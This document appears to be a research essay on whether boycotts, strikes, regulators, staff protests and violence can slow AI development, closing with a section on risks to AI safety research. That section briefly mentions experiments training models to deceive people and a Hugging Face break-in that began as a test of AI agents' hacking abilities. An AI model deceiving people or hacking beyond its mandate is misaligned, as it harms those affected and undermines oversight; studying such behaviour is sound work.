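New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, mainly because teachers feared cheating. The schools lifted the block that May. Students could use the chatbot on their own phones the whole time, and OpenAI didn't have to change anything.

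South Korean parents and teachers had more success against a product made for schools. In 2025 the government introduced digital textbooks with AI tutors. After one semester of complaints about screen time, errors and extra work, the National Assembly took away their status as official textbooks. Schools could still buy them as supplementary material, but about half of the schools using them stopped. The opponents won without an accident to help their case, because the product depended on the state as its buyer and the state answers to voters. A chatbot that students sign up for at home doesn't depend on the state in this way.

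### Driverless cars

Robotaxis, unlike chatbots, need permission to operate, and in California an accident took one company's driverless cars off the road after months of organized opposition had failed to. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials objected, and the fire chief complained that the cars blocked her crews, but California leaves these decisions to the state. Two months later, a Cruise car struck a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the accident. Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

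The DMV's order against Waymo also came from specific incidents. Since November 11, 2026, it has barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo cars had also entered construction zones in May, and the restrictions that followed had not solved the problem. The company stresses that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

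Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in every market. It kept driving on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week in mid-November, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the company's own analysis, its cars are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A good average record did not stop the regulator from restricting Waymo over one repeated fault. But the DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows it has fixed the fault, so this limit could end fairly soon.

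A political refusal can last much longer. New York law required a human driver, and in February 2026 Governor Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City because too few legislators supported it. Taxi drivers had fought the idea, and they needed no accident or new law because the existing law already kept driverless cars out. Companies, however, can offer chatbots without first getting them legalized, so opponents have to win a vote or a lawsuit to restrict one.

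### QuitGPT

Consumers can also act without a regulator. The youth-led campaign QuitGPT urges people to delete ChatGPT. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) attributes the campaign's rise to worries about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Supporters also object to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC that backs Trump. By June 2026, QuitGPT had counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026).

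The sharpest reaction came after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on February 27. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that people uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often the next day as they had the day before. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app after its maker, Anthropic, had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The backlash led OpenAI to change its Pentagon contract, but not ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised extra safeguards against surveillance of Americans, which TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* describes as full of loopholes.

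Any lasting loss of users is hard to find. Sensor Tower estimates that the ChatGPT app passed a billion monthly users in May, up 62 percent in a year. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users across all versions of ChatGPT in February and about 1.2 billion in early December. That is a gain of about a million users a day, enough to replace everyone who signed the QuitGPT pledge within a day, even if all of them had left for good.

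The pledges look only slightly more threatening when measured in revenue. Even if all 700,000 people had been paying $20 a month, which is unlikely, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, about a third of 1 percent of its annualized revenue in October.

Rival products have hurt OpenAI more than the boycott has. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion users by early 2026 because of growing competition, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's share then fell below 50 percent as consumers increasingly chose Google's Gemini. Many people add a second chatbot without giving up the first. Americans who used ChatGPT and installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026 spent only 5 percent less time on ChatGPT a month later, according to The Daily Star's *ChatGPT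 reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows*.

Consumers can easily punish one company by switching to a competitor, but switching does little to punish the industry. Bud Light lost roughly a quarter of its American sales in a 2023 boycott, but most of the drinkers who left bought another beer. Someone who cancels ChatGPT to pay for Claude moves money from one frontier developer to another.

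### Why people use what they dislike

Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey quoted in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. In that survey, from June 2025, 62 percent of respondents said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. At least 12 percent were therefore both worried and frequent users, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Some of them may have been counting AI in search engines or phones, which is hard to avoid.

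Programmers are a better example, because use and distrust of AI tools both rose within the same profession. In Stack Overflow's yearly survey, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76 percent in 2024 to 84 percent in 2025, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent. This shows that people keep using products they think less of, although distrusting a tool's answers isn't the same as opposing the industry.

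One explanation is that quitting makes life harder for the person who quits and hardly affects anything they are worried about. A student who gives up ChatGPT has to spend longer on her assignments, while the data center down the road runs as before. The disadvantage also grows as other people adopt the technology. Axios describes a 20-year-old at the University of North Carolina who feels she has to learn to use AI, even against her own ethics, to compete for jobs. If enough people feel the same way, using AI can itself make people resent it. Only 22 percent of Generation Z respondents told Gallup that AI excited them.

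The two trends may also partly involve different people. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, while most of the polls showing hostility are American, so growth in India or Brazil could have hidden a loss of hostile American users. The Sensor Tower figure on Claude is more useful because it covers Americans, but it includes only those who installed a rival app, not those who gave up AI altogether.

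A law binds everyone at once, so it avoids the problem that people face when they quit AI on their own. That may be why most heavy AI users in the Annenberg survey opposed a local data center but kept using AI.

### Sales to businesses

More than 60 percent of Americans who use AI use it for work, according to the research firm Emarketer, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Employers often choose and pay for the product, so an employee who hates it may have to use it anyway, unless a union can bargain over it. OpenAI had more than two million business customers in August 2026, by its own count.

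Customers of those businesses are no better placed to object, because they can't easily tell whether an insurer used Claude to process a claim or a retailer used ChatGPT to write its software. Similarly, European shoppers can't easily tell whether unlabelled meat came from animals fed genetically modified soy.

Consumers have more influence when a company advertises its use of AI. The language-learning app Duolingo drew an angry reaction in 2025 after its chief executive announced that it would put AI first and gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. He softened the message, and the app still had about 40 percent more daily users that spring than a year earlier. Other companies could respond by saying less about AI, which would make it even harder for customers to object.

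Business buyers also put pressure on developers, but over price. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that business customers had begun to focus on what they got for their money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

### How much of the training budget comes from consumers

OpenAI depends on consumers much less than it used to. In late 2024, consumer subscriptions brought in about 75 percent of its revenue, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying*. Consumers still supplied 60 percent at the start of 2026. Blake's (2026) *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* reports that businesses overtook consumers by August and supplied more than half of OpenAI's roughly $10 billion in third-quarter revenue.

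Businesses supply about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to PitchBook (2026), so consumers supply at most about a fifth. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra's account of Anthropic's stock market filing. Anthropic would therefore lose more revenue if those five companies left than if every consumer did.

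The two developers' percentages aren't fully comparable. When a cloud company resells a model, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's annualized revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion. If nearly all the extra money came from businesses, OpenAI's consumer share would drop from about half to a little over a third. But the $50 billion figure is the better guide to OpenAI's training budget, because OpenAI never receives the cloud companies' cut.

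Suppose a boycott as damaging as Bud Light's permanently cut OpenAI's consumer revenue by a quarter. The company would lose about an eighth of its total revenue, or some $6 billion a year. That is more than it spent on research compute in 2024, but its compute has grown several times over since then. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly doubled in the year to August. At that rate, the boycott would set its revenue back by about ten weeks, using the same formula that converts lost compute into lost time. Losing every consumer would set it back by about a year. Anthropic would lose at most 5 percent of its total revenue if it lost a quarter of its consumer revenue.

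These are estimates of lost revenue. The delay to training would probably be shorter, because developers also pay for compute with investors' money and can cut other spending first. A boycott would also save some money, since OpenAI has to run its models for all of ChatGPT's weekly users and only about one in twelve pays. If a tenth of the non-paying users left, OpenAI would lose perhaps $100 million a year in advertising, judging by its sales in August, but would have spare chips for research. So a boycott mainly by non-paying users could leave more compute for training in the short run, although OpenAI would also lose future subscribers.

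Google and Meta are even harder to hurt with a boycott. They pay for AI mostly with advertising on services such as Search and Instagram, so people would have to give up those services, not just Gemini or Meta AI, to threaten their training budgets. SpaceX has rockets and satellite internet to support its AI business. It still warns investors in its prospectus that public hostility could lead governments to restrict or prohibit the use of AI, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Such a ban could also take away business customers, which no boycott has come close to doing.

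## What strikes and labor contracts can restrict

A union can limit an employer's use of AI if the employer can't operate without the union's members. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, in what Coyle (2023) called one of the first major labor battles over generative AI. They won rules on pay, credit and consent, but neither union could stop AI companies from training models on its members' work.

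### What the writers and actors withheld

Studios need scripts before they can film, and actors while they film. On May 2, 2023, about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike. Late-night comedy shows went off the air immediately because they need new material every day, but studios could keep filming scripts they already had. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike on July 14, and most scripted production in the United States stopped. Actors also refused to promote finished films. The two strikes overlapped for about two and a half months. The writers' strike lasted 148 days, by Coyle's count, and the actors' strike lasted 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA.

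Both unions also wanted more money from streaming, so the strikes would probably have happened without AI. But the timing helped the unions win limits on AI. In 2023, a chatbot could at best write a rough draft of a script, and no program could replace an actor for a whole film, so the studios couldn't use AI to outlast the strikes. The studios also gave up little immediate profit by accepting limits on tools they barely used.

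### Scripts: credit and pay

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the writers originally demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train it on scripts written under the contract. The studios at first offered only annual meetings about technology.

The final contract, published by WGA (2023), addresses the first two demands by preventing studios from using AI text to cut a writer's pay. Under Article 72, AI is not a writer, and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns fees and credit. Suppose a studio normally pays $100,000 for a new screenplay and $35,000 for a rewrite (invented figures). If it generates a screenplay with ChatGPT and hires someone to rewrite it, it has to tell the writer where the draft came from and pay the full $100,000, plus the supplement it owes a writer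 who starts from nothing. The AI draft also can't reduce the writer's credit. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, it pays that writer only the rewrite fee.

So a studio may still generate scripts, but it saves no money by hiring a writer to fix one. The rule would protect writers much less if AI could produce a script that needed no fixing. Even then, studios would have one reason to hire people, because American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote by itself.

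Writers also have less freedom to use AI than studios do. A studio can't require a writer to use ChatGPT, but a writer needs the studio's consent to use it. The 2026 contract left all these rules unchanged (WGA, 2026).

### Digital replicas and invented actors

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a real performer's voice or appearance. Under the actors' 2023 contract, a producer who makes a replica of an actor for a film generally needs her consent to use it in new scenes and has to pay her for the days she would have worked if she had performed them herself.

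Consent requirements protect stars much better than beginners. In answers to members' questions, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica. Under the 2026 contract, producers need an "articulable business reason" to scan someone, but they don't automatically have to disclose that reason.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists other changes, many of which close gaps that appeared after 2023. Producers can now build a replica from ordinary film footage, so the protections apply whether or not the actor was scanned. From July 2027, producers will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, which they could do without consent under the old contract. An actor who supplies her own replica must receive at least the daily minimum rate.

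The new contract also bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio with a library of replicas could keep some productions going while the actors picketed. Article 72 of the writers' contract doesn't mention strikes, so it wouldn't stop a studio from generating scripts during the next one.

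Actors faced a different threat from "synthetics", computer-generated performers who don't resemble any identifiable person. In September 2025 the creator of a synthetic named Tilly Norwood said talent agents were interested in representing it, and SAG-AFTRA objected loudly. The 2023 contract only required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic. In 2026 the producers added that they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor.

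The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks that comparison leaves few uses for synthetics. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, he said that replicas and synthetics have nearly the same capabilities, but a replica belongs to someone who is owed money. One exception might be a character meant to be artificial. He may be right, but an arbitrator will ultimately decide what counts as significant value. The prospect of damages may deter producers more than the contract's wording does. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, the union can seek more than a human actor would have earned in the role.

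The actors' vote suggests little desire for another labor dispute. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Actors union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) described the negotiations as free of drama. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that 91.4 percent of those who voted approved the contract, but turnout was 19.3 percent. Fewer than one in five eligible members therefore voted for it.

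Both unions also accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones. They generally can't strike while a contract is running, so the writers have given up striking until May 2030 and the actors until the middle of that year. If AI improves enough by then to replace many of them, they will bargain from a weaker position than in 2023.

### Training on scripts and performances

The unions won the least on training. The writers demanded a ban on using their scripts to train AI, but their 2023 contract only preserved their right to argue later, in court or elsewhere, that such training is unlawful. SAG-AFTRA told its members it could return to the subject if courts or the Copyright Office found that training requires consent.

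The 2026 contracts add a rule that a studio licensing scripts or performances to an AI developer for training must tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal, including any payment to the people who did the work. The union can ask for a share, but the studio can refuse. WGA's *Know Your Rights* describes the writers' clause in somewhat stronger terms, as if the notice itself had to cover payment to writers.

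The duty to give notice also applies only if the developer pays the studio, isn't affiliated with it, and is training a commercial system open to the public. In 2024, the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film library for the studio's own use. A similar deal today would probably not require notice, because the public couldn't use the model. Amazon's studio signed the writers' contract, but it wouldn't have to give notice if it licensed scripts to Amazon for AI training, because the two are affiliated. Copying scripts without permission doesn't trigger the duty either, because the developer signs no license.

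The unions have therefore turned to the courts, where a ruling could bind AI developers directly. In October 2026 the writers, actors, directors and musicians jointly supported The New York Times in its copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers had already backed Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which used the publisher's case summaries to train a legal search tool. An appeals court ruled against Ross in September 2026 but distinguished its tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Even a victory that covered generative AI would help the studios first, since they usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission.

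### Did the contracts slow Hollywood's use of AI?

Studios kept adopting AI between the two contracts, most visibly in visual effects. In July 2025 Netflix announced that it had used generative AI in the finished footage of one of its own series for the first time, to show a building collapsing in the Argentine drama *El Eternauta*. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional tools.

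Studios may be shifting their use of AI to visual effects because labor contracts restrict it least there. Most visual effects artists have no union contract, and the definition of generative AI in the writers' contract excludes the older kinds of AI used in effects. But image generators are also well suited to effects work, so studios might have started there anyway.

Employment figures can't settle the effect of union contracts. By the WGA's count, television writing jobs fell 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, but the strike had interrupted that season and streaming companies were cutting back on new series. A fair test would compare union productions with non-union ones of similar size and type, but there seems to be no such study.

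The contracts have made AI a normal subject of bargaining. According to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, the directors also strengthened their authority over AI-generated footage in 2026 and won an employer-funded retraining program. Retraining helps people adapt to AI but does not slow it.

### Video games, ports and trucks

| Workers | Length of strike | What they could stop | Result |
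|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters, 2023 | 148 days | New scripts | AI text can't reduce a writer's pay or credit |
| Screen actors, 2023 | 118 days | Filming and promotion | Consent and pay for replicas |
| Video game performers, 2024–25 | More than ten months | Some recordings | Consent and disclosure for replicas |
| Dockworkers, 2024 | Three days | Ports from Maine to Texas | No fully automated equipment |
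| Truck drivers | None over driverless trucks | Little long-haul freight | Two California bills vetoed |

Video game performers, who provide characters' voices and movements, struck the longest of the four groups that stopped work and probably had the least power. From July 2024 to June 2025 they refused to work for large game companies, mainly over AI. But a game can be in development for years before it needs its final recordings, companies could recast a role or hire performers outside the union, and many games already in production were exempt. The union, SAG-AFTRA, increased the pressure by letting members work for developers that accepted its AI terms early.

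The performers won consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and they can suspend their consent during a strike. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (Smizer and Thomas, 2026) announced the release of the contract's full text only in January 2026, about half a year after members approved it.

A dispute during that strike showed that a consent rule protects the person being copied, but not the other actors who might have had the job. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk to players in an AI version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed to this, but SAG-AFTRA still filed a labor charge, arguing that the company should have bargained with the union before replacing work its members could do.

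About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed the East and Gulf coast ports on October 1, 2024. Bank analysts estimated that the strike cost the economy billions of dollars a day. Shippers could send some cargo to the Pacific coast, but nobody could relocate the ports. The union returned to work after three days, when employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years. The two sides settled automation in January 2025, with President-elect Trump publicly supporting the union. The contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment but lets employers add partly automated cranes if they also add jobs.

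Ports have a longer record with automation than Hollywood has with AI. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993. Three decades later, only a handful of American terminals had automated their container stacking. Union resistance is one likely reason, but automation has also performed worse than hoped. A 2018 McKinsey study found that it cut terminals' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but lowered their productivity by 7 to 15 percent. Because the economics were already doubtful, it is hard to tell, as with nuclear power, how much opposition slowed adoption.

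The Teamsters union wants a human driver in every heavy autonomous truck. It represents hundreds of thousands of UPS workers, but most long-haul truckload drivers, whose jobs driverless trucks threaten first, have no union. A strike at UPS would do little to stop driverless trucks from carrying other companies' freight across Texas. The Teamsters therefore turned to legislators. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill requiring human drivers, by 36 votes to 2 in the state senate, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He vetoed another in 2024.

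Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, in a state that allows them. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which made the truck, asked it to. Aurora said this person would only observe and wouldn't drive. Because Aurora depended on Paccar's trucks, Paccar quickly obtained something close to what the Teamsters had sought for years.

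In these cases, workers did best when the employer couldn't replace them or move the work, and when a stoppage immediately cost the employer money. How angry the workers were seems to have mattered less.

### Why a contract doesn't bind the developer

A labor contract binds the employers that sign it. Disney can't use an actor's replica without following the rules in the actors' contract, but OpenAI never signed that contract and can keep training its next model. A producer outside the contract can also make a film with no human actors and sell it online.

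Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Even if all their contracts restricted AI as tightly as Hollywood's do, developers could sell to the employers of the other 94 percent. Unions could reduce the use of AI in particular jobs, but they would probably have almost no effect on the money available for frontier training.

### When AI companies' own staff object

Employees of an AI company could interfere with training itself, because they do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles ruling out AI for weapons.

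After employees protested, Google let its Maven contract with the Pentagon run out rather than ending it early, though Pi and colleagues cite Maven as a case in which employees halted a company's contract. The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The employees changed what their own company did for several years but didn't stop the military from getting the technology.

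Google's staff had less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some employees began protesting in 2021, and in April 2024 a group occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. It had much more money at stake than in 2018, when its first Maven contract was worth about $9 million. Layoffs across the technology industry had also made its workers easier to replace.

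Employees can overrule the people in charge of a frontier AI developer, but they won't necessarily do it to slow the company down. The most powerful staff action at an AI company came after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, not investors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

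In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway, then amended it within days. Customers were deleting ChatGPT at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the employees contributed to the change. The amendment didn't satisfy everyone, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned a few days later.

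All these protests were about customers or leadership, and none tried to stop a training run. If a large group of researchers refused to train a model until certain safeguards were ready, they could delay it far more directly than a county's ban on data centers could. But researchers have strong reasons not to refuse. Many own shares whose value depends on the company staying ahead, and in October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. They may also expect a less careful rival to train a similar model. Their power could also shrink if AI takes over more of the research, just as replicas could have weakened an actors' strike.

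Public hostility might still make staff more willing to act, particularly if friends and family disapprove of their work. But very few of them have a union to act through. In 2025, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London employees sought to join one, partly because of the company's military contracts.

### Which side the construction unions take

Construction unions could in principle block data centers by refusing to build them. Between 1971 and 1974, the New South Wales branch of Australia's Builders Labourers Federation refused to work on more than 40 developments that residents or conservationists opposed, and saved parks and historic districts in Sydney. The union's national leaders took over the branch in 1975 and ended most of the bans.

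American construction unions have mostly sided with developers. Their national federation, North America's Building Trades Unions, supports data center construction, which gives its members much of the work. In Saline Township, Michigan, where the township board had refused the rezoning, the project's backers promised 2,500 union construction jobs and about 450 permanent jobs on the site. Electricians who move from project to project benefit from every new data center, even though the people living near one have to put up with the noise and have only a small chance of getting a permanent job there.

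The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers represents many power line workers as well as electricians who wire data centers, so one project can benefit both groups. Agreements covering large union construction projects commonly forbid strikes until the work is finished.

Construction unions' support for a project depends on who gets the jobs. In California, they have often challenged the environmental reviews of power plants and other large projects, then dropped their objections once the developer agreed to hire union labor. They could do the same to a data center built by non-union contractors. Governor-elect Hinojosa's demand for union labor in Texas would similarly give unions a reason to support a moratorium at first and renewed construction later.

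Organized labor is therefore likely to press for limits on AI at work while helping to build the data centers that run it. Actors can support their union's efforts to restrict AI while electricians support their union's work wiring data centers.

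## Whether opposition would reach safety research

By December 2026, no vote, lawsuit or protest had clearly stopped any AI safety research. Hardly anyone has studied whether one could, so most of the evidence is indirect. It consists of a few figures on compute and access, some violent attacks, and two older cases in which alarm stopped research meant to reduce a danger.

### Who loses compute first

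A company short of chips can take them from its users, the researchers building its next model, its safety team, or academics who use its models for free. Nothing obliges it to spare the safety team. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the White House accord sets no minimum amount of compute for safety.

The best figure on safety teams' share of compute comes from Anthropic, which estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, according to Gan, and one week may not be typical.

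If research takes half of a company's compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, and safety experiments take 6 percent of research compute, they use 3 percent of the total. If blocked data centers then reduced the company's compute by 5 percent, ending all safety experiments would make up for only three-fifths of the loss. But safety research uses so little compute that a company could halve it without customers noticing.

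The harm from such a cut would depend on the kind of research. In Gan's model, half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because some of it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute used for it. On those assumptions, halving safety compute would slow learning by about 15 percent. The loss would be greater for a team that has to train its own models to run experiments.

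Safety teams have run short of compute even without public opposition. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had never delivered it. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then broke up the team. The company's total compute was growing quickly throughout this period.

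Gan also asks where the compute should come from if a regulator wanted more of it to go to safety. Taking it from customers would reduce their service immediately, while taking it from capability research would delay better AI models. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and with a share that high, taking the compute from capability research is the better choice under the model. A company protecting its next AI model would take it from customers instead. A rule reserving compute for safety would also be hard to enforce, because some safety research makes AI models more capable and a company could relabel capability work as safety research.

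### Academics' access to models

Academics have the weakest claim on a company's compute, because the company can stop giving them credits without losing revenue. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that offer frontier models or compute to academics, six of which belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. Six of the ten didn't state how long access lasts, and seven didn't report whether researchers used it or what resulted. The study shows how insecure free access is, but because the programs serve science in general, it doesn't show how much safety research depends on that access.

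A university can also block access that a company has granted. Lavinda, a chemist, received a workspace with 25 seats for a research group. The university's policy required staff to consult the technology department before acquiring even free AI products. Eighteen days after the request, the department had sent only an automated ticket. The delay looks like bureaucracy rather than hostility, but a university whose students and faculty disliked AI could also block access by leaving requests unanswered.

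Researchers can avoid depending on a company by downloading a model with public weights and running it on a university's own computers. This works well for studying how models function internally, but less well for finding out what the newest closed models can do. University computing centers may also meet local opposition. New York's pause exempts research and educational facilities, but in Michigan, residents and officials of Ypsilanti Township fought a $1.25 billion computing center that the University of Michigan planned with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The university's public mission did not persuade the township. Some opponents objected to the laboratory's work on nuclear weapons, however, so a center for AI safety might meet less opposition.

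### Firebombs and broken windows

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Prosecutors say the attacker was a 20-year-old Texan who also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and who carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In June, police were looking for a woman who may have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). The list apparently named executives rather than safety researchers, but a fire at the headquarters would have endangered both.

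Late on September 15, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, hours before the start of an AI conference it had helped organize, according to The Canadian Press's *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. His warnings didn't deter the vandals, who may not have known about them. Luccioni and LaCroix mention an attack on a more obvious target in Amsterdam, where activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction.

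There is no sign that any of these attacks interrupted research, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on recruitment or on what researchers are willing to publish. Companies have taken small precautions. Wired reported that in November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a threat from someone once linked to an activist group. The company also advised them to take off their badges when leaving and not to wear its logo.

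Harassment can drive people out of a field without any vote or law. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up his research on primates after animal rights activists targeted his family and left a firebomb meant for a colleague. Safety research could be vulnerable to similar pressure because so few people do it. But no one is known to have singled out AI safety researchers in this way.

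### Whether people tell safety researchers from the companies

Pollsters don't seem to have asked what the public thinks of AI safety researchers. The 68 percent in the Annenberg survey who want more regulation of AI would presumably want it tested, but they may distrust testers employed by OpenAI.

Luccioni and LaCroix, like Schneier and Sanders, see the companies' warnings of catastrophe as a form of advertising, and they add that the warnings distract from existing harms. Anyone who accepts this will tend to see a company's safety team as part of its marketing.

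Independent groups can more easily distance themselves from AI companies, though many have financial ties to the industry. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside research. The Astralis Foundation, by contrast, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If hostility to the industry keeps growing, more safety groups may have to choose between company funding and public trust.

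### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread. Virologists who do this work, known as gain-of-function research, say it helps them recognize which animal viruses could start a pandemic. Critics feared that a virus could escape from the laboratory and cause one. That summer, workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and other government scientists had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Scientists made most of the public case for a pause, and no mass movement backed it.

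The pause lasted 38 months. It effectively halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon made exceptions for ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and by early 2019 it had approved two projects on H5N1 bird flu.

There is little evidence that virologists moved the halted experiments abroad. But the pause covered only US federal funding, and its definition of the affected research was open to interpretation. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to bat coronavirus research it was helping to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so that research continued. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, this time after years of public suspicion about the origin of Covid-19.

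Some AI safety researchers create a small version of a danger to study it. They train models to deceive people, then check whether anyone can detect the deception. Others measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Opponents could easily make either experiment sound reckless, particularly after an accident.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident that began as a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The main political response was to demand better controls and outside auditors, and nobody in power tried to stop companies from running such tests. Officials seem to have blamed the company's carelessness more than the testing.

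A funding pause would also work differently in AI than in virology. The NIH paid for a large part of the virology it halted, while companies and private donors pay for most AI safety research. If the federal government stopped paying for experiments with deceptive models, university researchers with federal grants would have to stop. Companies could continue the same experiments on stronger models, with fewer outsiders able to check the results.

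### Harvard's balloon

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, never took place. Harvard researchers wanted to send a balloon about 20 kilometers up, release up to 2 kilograms of material such as chalk dust, and measure how it behaved. The results would have helped scientists judge whether such particles could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and what damage they might do.

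The first flight, planned for June 2021 in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected anyway. They argued that the technology was too dangerous to pursue and could weaken efforts to cut emissions. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation canceled the flight in March 2021. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, about ten years after the researchers first proposed it.

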